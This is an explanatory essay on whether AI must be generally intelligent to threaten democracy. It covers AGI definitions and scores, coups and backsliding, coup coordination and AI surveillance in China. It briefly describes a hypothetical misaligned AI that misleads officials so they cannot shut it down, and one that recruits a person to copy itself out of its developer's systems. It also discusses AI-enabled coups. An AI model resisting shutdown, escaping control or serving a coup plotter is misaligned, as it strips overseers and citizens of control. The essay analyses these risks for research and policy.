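# Does AI Need General Intelligence to Threaten Democracy?

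## What counts as a threat to democracy, and what makes an AI narrow or general?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that normally require human thought, such as recognizing a face, writing a speech or planning a series of actions. Researchers, officials and company leaders have warned that it could help someone overthrow a democratic government or weaken one from within. They disagree about how capable the AI would have to be. Some worry mainly about future systems that would surpass human experts in most fields. Others point to face recognition, automated propaganda and armed drones, none of which needs general intelligence. The disagreement is partly factual, but it also arises because writers mean very different things by "general intelligence".

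### Who threatens democratic institutions

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, defines democracy as a system of government in which the people hold political power, rather than monarchs or oligarchs. Citizens use that power mainly by voting for representatives. But voting alone doesn't keep power with citizens, because a ruler who controls the vote count, the courts and the army can hold regular elections without ever losing. Citizens keep power through a whole set of democratic institutions, the bodies and rules that let them choose, constrain and remove their rulers. These include elections, legislatures, courts, a civil service that follows the law, civilian control of the military and a free press. Anything that could stop these institutions from working is a threat to democracy, whether it happens overnight, as in a coup, or through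 years of backsliding, in which elected leaders remove the checks on themselves one at a time.

Summerfield and colleagues sort AI's possible effects on democracy by what they damage. Epistemic effects concern citizens' ability to make informed choices, material effects concern the workings of elections and administration, and foundational effects concern democratic principles such as accountability and a fair balance of power and wealth. These categories help show where harm might appear. Asking who acts is more helpful for judging how capable an AI must be, because a person who uses AI can supply abilities that the software lacks.

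In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) group risks in roughly this way, according to which actor, if any, has bad intent. They define misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, and give the example of a hacker who gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. This definition leaves out some threats to democracy, because an AI system's buyers and makers can also use it against democratic institutions. If an interior ministry orders a system for tracking dissidents and the contractor builds exactly that, the system is being used as its developer intended, but the danger is no smaller.

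An AI could also act for itself. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" so broadly that it covers even an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training. An AI that misled officials so that they could no longer switch it off would be a clear case of misalignment.

Finally, there may be no one in particular to blame. Shah and colleagues use the term "structural risks" for harms that arise when many people, organizations and AI systems interact, and that changing any one of them would not have prevented. Suppose thousands of public offices each hand some decisions to software, for sensible reasons, until no official can explain or reverse a ruling. Citizens would have lost a means of holding the government to account, even though nobody planned it. Plain mistakes, such as a voter-roll program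 removing eligible citizens, are similar in that no one intends them.

These groups overlap. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. They add that the grouping applies to AI in general, not only to the most advanced kind.

### Breadth, depth and autonomy

Developers build or train narrow AI for one task or a small family of tasks, such as recognizing faces or ranking the posts in a social media feed. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks without being rebuilt for each, though it doesn't have to match people at all of them. A familiar example is the large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learns a good deal about the world by learning to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI)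 would match capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would greatly surpass the best humans at nearly all of them. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) places AGI and superintelligence on one continuum.

How well a system performs is separate from how many things it can do. Musser's examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* are a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs, which were barely articulate but general.

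Many later writers start from a grid in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper. The rows measure performance, or depth, which is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. The columns measure generality, or breadth, which is the range of tasks on which the system reaches that level. The grid's examples date from September 2023.

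| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, detectors of abusive comments | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
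| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

A general AI system is rated by its minimum performance over most tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise its rating. In 2023 the leading language models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but remained at the Emerging level in most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI". They left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but short of 100%, since each person's abilities also vary from task to task.

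The grid's two columns measure breadth only crudely. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as an either-or property. Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), uses five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. In policing, for example, a program that matches faces is narrow, and one that also recognizes license plates and ways of walking is a little less so. If the system also included a model that reads private messages, drafts a list of people to arrest and answers an officer's questions about the list, few people would still call it narrow, although it could not run a business or prove a theorem.

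AI systems also differ in autonomy, which is how much they do without a person directing them. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that acts entirely on its own. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but the people who deploy a very capable system can still keep it under close direction. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that power and risk are greatest when high autonomy, generality and intelligence are combined, as they were only in humans when the essay appeared.

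Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale links different threats to democracy to different roles for AI. They associate radicalization and targeted manipulation with AI as a consultant, a role they thought a narrow system could fill, such as a recommender that picks what a user watches next. They associate concentration of power with fully autonomous agents, which they expected only from Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence. They also suggest that at every level below Expert AGI, risks probably stem more from what people do with AI than from the AI itself. These are the judgments of one company's researchers and have no experiment behind them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry, that the choice of tests and any later revision of the levels remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them. Many critics of the AGI-centered view dispute that concentration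 of power requires anything close to Virtuoso AGI.

### Putting a number on general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the test that the grid lacked. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill at each. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of intelligence testing. Ten abilities are worth ten points each, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. To earn the two points for common sense, for instance, a system must exceed 85% on one set of questions about everyday physical situations and 80% on another about ordinary moral judgments, without a search engine.

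Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
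| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call such an uneven profile "jagged". They add that developers can make a system look more general than it is by using a very long prompt in place of memory and a search tool in place of reliable recall.

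There are good reasons not to rely on the total. Equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, and they make hearing count as much as reasoning, even though hearing includes a sense of rhythm, which is no use to a propagandist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind grid, finds that existing efforts to measure progress still miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. More important for politics, an AI with a low total could still be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues list several strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one able to plan and carry out sophisticated cyber campaigns against energy grids, financial systems and defense networks.

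### Has AGI already arrived?

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that generally intelligent artificial systems exist "by reasonable standards" (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply, objects more to the question than to the argument, and points out that the four scholars shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The shift matters because a system can be general, in the sense of broad, without reaching human level in every area.

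The dispute spread beyond academic journals on September 3, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, described AGI to reporters as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", then closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, declared soon afterwards that "AGI has arrived".

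AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither executive named a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted. Astra still performed impressively on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning from step to step. ARC Prize, which created the puzzles, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. That October, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis still placed AGI in the future. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives his estimate as 2028 or perhaps 2029, with several technical limits left to overcome.

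This disagreement is more about which abilities the word requires than about what current models can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks breadth is enough. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. Morris and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this claim, arguing that a model that can attempt mathematics but is often wrong is not yet good enough at it for its breadth to count. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, would require a system to learn far more from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Hendrycks and colleagues would look at memory. People plotting to seize a state could ignore these debates, since they would want to know whether the available systems could do the jobs they had in mind.

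### Uneven ability in late 2026

A single model can perform much better on some kinds of task than on others. AGI Society lists results that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well an AI operates a computer. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests how well an AI automates work.

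Each test has its own scale, so the gaps between these percentages are only a rough guide. Still, AI may get further in some kinds of work than in others partly because the results are easier to check. A computer can immediately check whether a step in a proof holds, so a system can keep trying until it does, but no program can certify that a report has identified the right finding. Much political work, such as judging whom to trust or how a crowd will react, is similarly hard to check. Breaking into an election office's computers is closer to the proof, because the attacker can see whether the attempt worked.

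### Whose abilities count?

Where one system is weak at part of a job, another system or a person can do that part. This makes it ambiguous to ask whether AI needs general intelligence to threaten democracy. The question could mean any of the following:

- Must one system be general?
- Must a set of systems together cover many tasks?
- Must people and AI together cover them?

Definitions of AGI mostly suit the single-system question because they rate one system at a time. AGI Society applies this strictly and does not credit one system with another's work. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. OpenAI said that an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proof, and that Astra then put it into checkable form and verified it. The proof had not yet been independently checked when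 AGI Society was written, but even a correct proof would not show that Astra could have found it on its own.

A citizen under surveillance has little reason to care whether the work is done by one general system or several narrow ones. One program might recognize faces, another rank posts and another steer drones, and together they could perform a wide range of tasks while each stayed narrow. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI itself may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can, and Genewein counts better coordination among agents as one of four routes to superintelligence. The hard part is coordinating the programs, because someone or something has to notice that a face match matters, decide what the drones should do about it and change the plan when it fails. If software does this, it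 may need to be quite general itself.

People can do the joining instead. A security chief has the general intelligence to read the matches, choose the targets and give the orders. The AI then only has to supply what the chief lacks, such as the capacity to watch a whole city. On this view, the measure of the threat is how many people the AI makes unnecessary, because anyone the plan still needs can refuse.

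How general an AI must be to threaten democracy also depends on who is acting. An AI acting for itself cannot count on human help, so it or its fellow systems would have to do nearly all the work, unless it could trick or pay people into doing the rest. A government that uses AI already employs people who can help. When the damage comes from many separate decisions, no person or AI has to plan it.

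## What does it take to overthrow a democracy or dismantle it from within?

Anyone who wants unchecked power in a democracy has to get past the people who run its institutions. Military officers can try to do this by force, a president by decree, and an elected government through new laws and appointments. In every case, they depend on people who could refuse to cooperate.

### Coups, executive coups and backsliding

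Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count a coup attempt only when soldiers or other members of the state elite openly and illegally try to remove the chief executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The hard-liners who deposed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 therefore failed, because they held power for only three days. Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which about half (227) succeeded. Most coup attempts are bloodless. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne exclude.

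Coups have become rarer since the 1960s. Twelve succeeded in both 1963 and 1966, whereas the decade before 2021 averaged about one a year, according to the news site Noon Post, which draws on Powell and Thyne's later data. Coups have since partly revived, and Noon Post counts at least ten successful and seven failed ones since 2020, most of them in French-speaking countries. The revival has been mainly in Africa. Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* reported about a year after Myanmar's coup of February 2021 that Myanmar's was the only attempt outside Africa since 2016.

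*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) shows that the chance of a coup against a democracy fell to a thirty-year low after 1995 and, despite a slight rise later, stayed well below its 1960s level. Soldiers who seize power now usually promise to restore democracy soon. Coup leaders made such promises in 35% of successful coups before 1990 and 85% afterwards. Most of these promises went unfulfilled, but making them suggests that coup leaders don't expect to rule by force alone.

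In an executive coup, a sitting leader breaks the law to escape limits on their power. Powell and Thyne don't count these as coups because nobody is trying to unseat the leader. Bermeo counts five in democracies during the 1990s, including Peru's in 1992, but only one between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

Bermeo uses "backsliding" for all these events. The narrower sense used here matches what she calls executive aggrandizement, which works through votes and decrees that look lawful. Turkey shows how much lawmaking this takes. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government passed more than five hundred laws in its first two years. In 2010 it won a referendum on some two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the body that oversees judges, and within six months more than three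 thousand judges had lost their posts. Erdoğan needed a parliamentary majority and repeated election victories for all this, but not military force. One observer told researchers whom Bermeo cites that "only amateurs steal elections on election-day" now, as even election cheating has moved away from the ballot box and toward slower manipulation.

Backsliding is now much more common than coups. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual report of the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, finds that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005 and a peak of 50 in 2021. Governments censor the media in 32 of the 44 and repress civil society in 30. Backsliding typically takes about a decade, but it can be quick. The report finds that only six one-year declines anywhere since 2000 were larger than the decline of American democracy in 2025. Five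 of those six followed military coups, and the other followed an executive coup in Tunisia.

Researchers disagree about how often backsliding ends in dictatorship. Of the 44 countries, 28 began as democracies, and 15 of these are no longer democracies. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to backslide is more likely to break down than to survive. But their count covers only declines still under way in 2025, so it leaves out countries that have reversed course, such as Brazil and Poland, as well as Turkey, where the decline ended because democracy had already broken down. *Why Democracies Survive* covers 1920 to 2019 and finds that democracies survived backsliding more often than they broke down after it.

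Some scholars also doubt the trend. V-Dem relies heavily on experts' ratings, and *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) found little sign of global decline over the previous decade in electoral competitiveness, media freedom or limits on executives. The study came out before the American changes of 2025. Neither side disputes that elected leaders have dismantled democracy in countries such as Hungary and Turkey.

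### Why rulers need other people

No leader can guard a parliament, collect taxes and count votes alone. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues built a general theory on this fact in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They use the term "winning coalition" for the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy this coalition is large, because a leader needs the support of about half the voters. In a dictatorship it may be a few generals, party bosses and police chiefs.

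The size of the coalition affects how a leader treats everyone else. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 gold coins to spend. If ten backers are enough, the ruler can give each of them 100 coins and ignore the rest of the country. If the ruler needs 1,000 backers, each gets only one coin, so it makes more sense to spend the money on roads or schools that all of them can use. A technology that let a ruler manage with fewer supporters would therefore make a takeover easier and weaken the ruler's reasons to govern well afterwards.

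Supporters contribute labor and authority. A clerk who processes benefit claims supplies mostly labor, which software might take over. A legislator supplies a vote that the law recognizes, and software has no such vote even if it can write excellent speeches. To do without legislators, a leader has to change the law or get everyone else to ignore it.

Soldiers can remove the ruler they protect. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and coups removed more than two-thirds of them. A ruler who fears mass protests needs an army that can crush them, but such an army can also take over, and its generals know how badly the ruler needs them. Keeping the army weak leaves the ruler vulnerable to the protesters. If obedient machines replaced the soldiers, whoever could reprogram them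 would be in the generals' position.

Even people in high office need support throughout the military to carry out a coup. According to Powell and Thyne, Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed in his 1962 coup attempt because he couldn't win that support.

### Seoul, December 3, 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had an army, a legal pretext and the advantage of surprise. He announced martial law at 10:23 p.m., according to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*. It was the country's first such declaration since 1980. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that he had called 11 cabinet members to his office beforehand, but several later testified that he told them of his decision without asking for their views.

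The constitution allows a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members to end martial law, so Yoon had to stop them from voting. Police and soldiers surrounded the building. Special forces were to arrive by helicopter, but a colonel in the capital's defense command refused them entry to Seoul's airspace three times because nobody had given a clear purpose for the flight. The Diplomat (2025) puts the delay at more than 40 minutes, during which lawmakers climbed over the walls and a crowd gathered.

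Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, had sent the troops to the Assembly on the defense minister's orders. Three days later, he said he had disobeyed an order to drag the lawmakers out, because he judged it "clearly illegal" (Bloomberg, *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers*, 2024). He also refused to issue live ammunition (The Washington Times, 2024). An army commander later said the order to drag the lawmakers out came from Yoon himself (Reuters, *South Korea's Yoon gave orders to 'drag out' MPs during martial law*, 2024). Yoon also phoned Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, to demand help with arrests. Hong didn't carry out the order because it made no sense to him (I-CONnect, *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*).

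Lower-ranking soldiers resisted less openly. They broke windows to get in but then hesitated, and an opposition aide quoted in The Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders* said they seemed to turn a blind eye to lawmakers entering. Nobody fired a shot. By 1 a.m. the Assembly had voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, the Council on Foreign Relations writes, and at least one young soldier bowed in apology as the special forces left. The motion needed 151 votes, so the troops could have blocked it by keeping out just 40 of those 190 lawmakers.

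It's hard to say how much of this was principle. Kwak gave his account to opposition lawmakers when he had good reason to distance himself from the plot. Another lawmaker said soldiers were "soft-pedaling" their orders, and Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) suggests they may have remembered the prosecutions after earlier coups. Vague orders and an angry crowd also helped stop the plan. Still, the plan needed many people to act quickly on orders they had reason to doubt, and it failed because enough of them were slow or unwilling.

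Any officer whom a plotter approaches has to weigh the penalties for failure, which were severe in Yoon's case. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and in February 2026 another court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. He appealed that verdict. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court gave him and his former defense minister 23 years each in a separate case, over drones sent into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports that the former head of military counterintelligence got 10 years.

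### A coup as a coordination game

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will probably do. He interviewed officers about coups and compiled a dataset of all known attempts from 1950 to 2000. According to a review in War on the Rocks, most of the officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'. Singh therefore rejects the idea that a coup is a battle, which the stronger force wins, or an election, in which officers back the side they prefer.

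A simple example shows how this works. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is Singh's. Suppose that joining a winning coup is worth 1 to an officer, that joining a failed coup costs 3, and that staying out is worth 0. If the officer thinks that the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, the expected value of joining is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3.

This is greater than 0 only when *p* is greater than 3/4, so the officer joins only if success looks more than 75% likely. Joining is worth −0.6 at a 60% chance of success and 0.2 at 80%.

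Officers' beliefs about a coup's chances can be self-fulfilling, even when their opinion of the government stays the same. If every officer believes that success is 80% likely, they all join and the coup succeeds. If the same officers believe that it is 60% likely, they all stay out and the coup fails.

Changing the payoffs moves the threshold:

- **Harsher punishment.** If joining a failed coup costs 9 instead of 3, an officer needs to be more than 90% sure of success.
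- **Threats against those who stay out.** If the plotters, once in power, would impose a cost of 1 on officers who stayed neutral, the threshold falls from 75% to 60%.
- **Conscience.** If an officer counts breaking the law as a loss of 2 whatever the outcome, even a successful coup is worth −1, and no chance of success is high enough.

Plotters can do least about the last case, because better odds don't help. Kwak described himself as that kind of officer, while the soldiers Semafor describes could have been responding to the odds and the likely punishment.

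On this account, a plotter mainly has to change what officers expect. Australian Outlook describes this as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected, which Singh calls "making a fact". The message must also be public. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh borrows from Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A colonel who hears on national radio that the coup is winning also learns that every other colonel has heard the news, unlike one who hears it in a private telephone call. This is why plotters so often seize the station first.

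A minority can also win this way. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson imagines a plotter with a tenth of the military who seizes key buildings, silences the main commanders and announces victory. The other nine-tenths may all prefer the old government, but each unit hears no opposition and concludes that the rest have accepted the new one. Another method he takes from Singh's book is to gather the top commanders in a room and announce that everyone there supports the coup, expecting that nobody will object.

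Singh's evidence doesn't rule out simpler explanations. He found that coups led from lower ranks tend to fail, partly, he argues, because other officers doubt that such plotters can win. But senior officers also command more soldiers, so a theory of coups as battles would predict the same pattern. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* also objects that in one of Singh's own examples, the plot collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, which looks more like loyalty than failed messaging. Expectations probably decide what uncommitted officers do, but a few people who would refuse to join whatever the odds can stop a plot before it reaches the others.

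### When machines replace some of the soldiers

Suppose a plot needs 60 of a country's 100 military units. If all 100 are made up of people, the plotter has to win over 60% of them. If 40 are instead machines that obey the plotter, the plot needs only 20 of the 60 human units, or one in three.

| Machine units that obey the plotter | Human units left | Human units needed | Share of human units needed |
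|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

The machines also change what the human officers expect. Suppose everyone expects about a third of human units to join. With no machines, that comes to 33 of the 60 units needed, so the coup looks doomed and even sympathetic officers stay out. If machines make up 40 of the 100 units, a third of the 60 human units is 20, which brings the total to exactly 60. The same rate of disloyalty is now enough for the coup to succeed, so officers who work this out have a reason to join.

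Automating part of an army could make a coup easier or harder, depending on whom the machines obey. If the 40 machines reliably refused unlawful orders, the plotter would need all 60 human units, and a single refusal would stop the coup. If the machines' obedience were uncertain, the plotter would also have to worry that they might refuse.

The example also assumes that every unit is equally useful and that the machines need no one to fuel, repair or direct them. If 40 machine units relied on a few human maintenance crews, those crews could stop all 40 by walking away. Davidson's scenario suggests that a well-placed tenth of the army may sometimes be enough, in which case a small number of machines could matter more than the table implies.

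Backsliding offers fewer chances for this kind of replacement. It depends mainly on the votes of citizens, legislators and judges, which no machine can cast. An elected leader can instead try to influence the voters, replace the judges, or frighten the legislators. The leader's skill also matters. *Democracy in Trouble* compares countries where elected leaders succeeded in dismantling democracy with similar ones where they failed. The leaders who failed made serious mistakes, including policy blunders and miscalculations that lost them their jobs. Better advice might have saved some of them. Moving gradually can also help a leader, because small steps give opponents no obvious moment to unite. This is part of Haggard and Kaufman's explanation in *Backsliding*.

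### The jobs to be done

The table below lists the main tasks in a coup or in backsliding. Every attacker needs some of these more than others. For example, a colonel planning a coup can leave most of the legal work until later, while an elected leader may never need soldiers.

The test in the last column is whether the attacker could still get the job done if the people who now do it refused. AI that only helps those people work faster does not meet this test. For example, a police force that uses software to search video still depends on officers who can leak the results or refuse to act on them.

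| Task | What it involves | Who does it now | What would count as AI replacing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Holding key buildings, blocking a legislature, arresting opponents | Soldiers, police and presidential guards | Machines seize and hold a defended building, and detain people, after soldiers and police have refused |
| Monitoring | Finding opponents and spotting disloyal officers | Intelligence officers, police and informers | Software identifies and locates the right people without analysts or informers |
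| Persuasion | Winning elections, justifying each step, convincing the army that a coup has succeeded | Politicians, party workers, broadcasters and friendly journalists | AI-made messages change enough minds or expectations without trusted people to deliver them |
| Administration | Collecting taxes, paying salaries, running services and elections | Civil servants and local officials | The government keeps working through a mass strike or resignation of its staff |
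| Legal work | Drafting laws and decrees, changing constitutions, deciding cases | Government lawyers, legislators and judges | AI drafts the texts, and officials treat them as binding without the approval of anyone free to refuse |
| Strategy and coordination | Choosing the moment, bargaining with allies, directing many groups, changing a plan that fails | The leader, close advisers and senior officers | AI plans and directs the whole operation, and adapts it, without a circle of human planners who could expose it |

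## How much political control does AI surveillance already give?

Governments have probably automated monitoring further than any other job in a takeover. Much of it uses face recognition, a narrow technology that police forces were buying in bulk years before ChatGPT appeared. It is harder to tell how much these purchases help a ruler stay in power, because the governments that buy the most surveillance tend to be those expecting trouble.

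### From a camera to an arrest

In August 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang, a province in northeastern China, ordered a face-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found the contract among almost three million that Chinese government bodies issued between 2013 and 2019. A surveillance system of this kind typically works in five steps:

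1. Cameras, phones, checkpoints and websites collect pictures, locations and messages.
2. Recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and looks for a similar list among the photographs on file. Voice recognition does much the same with recordings.
3. A database links the match to other records, such as the person's phone number, car, travel, purchases and relatives.
4. A program scores the person for risk, using fixed rules or patterns in past cases, and raises an alert if the score passes a cutoff.
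5. Police decide what to do about the alert, and may question, follow or detain the person.

Recognition and scoring are the steps that use AI, and narrow AI is enough for both. Linking mostly requires getting different offices to share their databases.

Narrow programs are much worse at making sense of ordinary writing. A keyword filter can find the word "protest" in a message, but it won't detect a plan in "meet at the bridge at eight, bring blank paper". A large language model might, and it can also translate the message, summarize ten years of someone's mail and answer an officer's question about who introduced whom. None of this requires AGI. Without such models, people have to do the reading, so a state can collect far more than it can use. In Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude,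 warns that AI can now assemble scattered and individually harmless data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

Evidence that governments already use language models this way is recent and patchy. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (2025) describes a database of 133,000 pieces of text meant for a language model that picks out politically sensitive posts, including political satire and complaints about corrupt police. The leak did not reveal who built the system. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with proposals for monitoring systems. One proposed system would compare police records with the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The requests don't show whether anyone built these systems. *The Limits of Authoritarian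 AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) notes that China's rules for generative AI call for human review of politically sensitive functions.

### Xinjiang

The best-known attempt to join all five steps is in Xinjiang, the region of northwestern China where most of the country's Uyghurs live. Police there have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phone searches and home visits, then sends officers to investigate the people it flags. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a copy of the phone app that officers used. The app treated people as suspicious if they used too much electricity, rarely talked to neighbors or often avoided the front door. Much of its logic seemed to consist of simple rules, such as telling officers to investigate a driver who was not the car's registered owner.

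The *China Cables*, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, include a police bulletin reporting that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" (internment camps) and put another 706 in criminal detention.

The software behind this was fairly crude. Xinjiang's government could lock up so many people because it had enough police, officials and guards to act on the software's flags, and because its leaders were willing to detain many people who had done nothing wrong. The platform did little to replace people who could refuse orders, since it created work for a great many of them.

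### Does face recognition reduce protest?

So much else happened in Xinjiang that it's impossible to say what the software contributed. Beraja and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of face recognition across China. They took 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They matched these with 28,023 contracts between security agencies and companies that make face recognition. Their unit of comparison was one prefecture, an administrative area below the province, in one three-month period.

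Beraja and colleagues found that local police bought more of this software in the quarter after unrest, so the prefectures with the most software were often those that had seen unrest. Simply comparing them with prefectures that had little software would be misleading, because it could make it look as though the cameras had caused the protests.

To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. They gave a statistical program 18 daily measurements, such as rainfall, thunder and air pressure, and had it pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted little, but it mattered on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, presumably because on other days there was no protest to encourage or discourage. They could then test whether weather equally favorable to protest led to less unrest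 in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI.

Favorable weather raised unrest less in prefectures with more security AI. The figures here are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each quantity typically varies. In a prefecture with an average stock of security AI, one extra unit of favorable weather raised unrest by about 0.92 units. Each unit of AI above the average reduced that effect by about 0.23, so in a prefecture one unit above average, the same weather raised unrest by about 0.69 units, a quarter less.

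Two further results support the explanation. Where police had bought both face recognition and high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. This would be expected if footage is of little use until software can identify the people in it. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that well-run or technology-minded local governments just have fewer protests.

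A year after buying the software, police departments were also hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits were given desk jobs rather than patrols. So AI replaced some of the people a local ruler would otherwise need, but it increased the need for others who could interpret its output.

The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. In two of the four versions of the main calculation, the result misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Although the weather was outside their control, police departments chose how much AI to buy, so heavy buyers may differ from other departments in ways that the checks missed. The study also counts incidents without measuring how large or threatening they were. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. They have good evidence for a more modest claim, that face recognition makes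 small local protests somewhat less common in a state that already has a large police force and few limits on using it.

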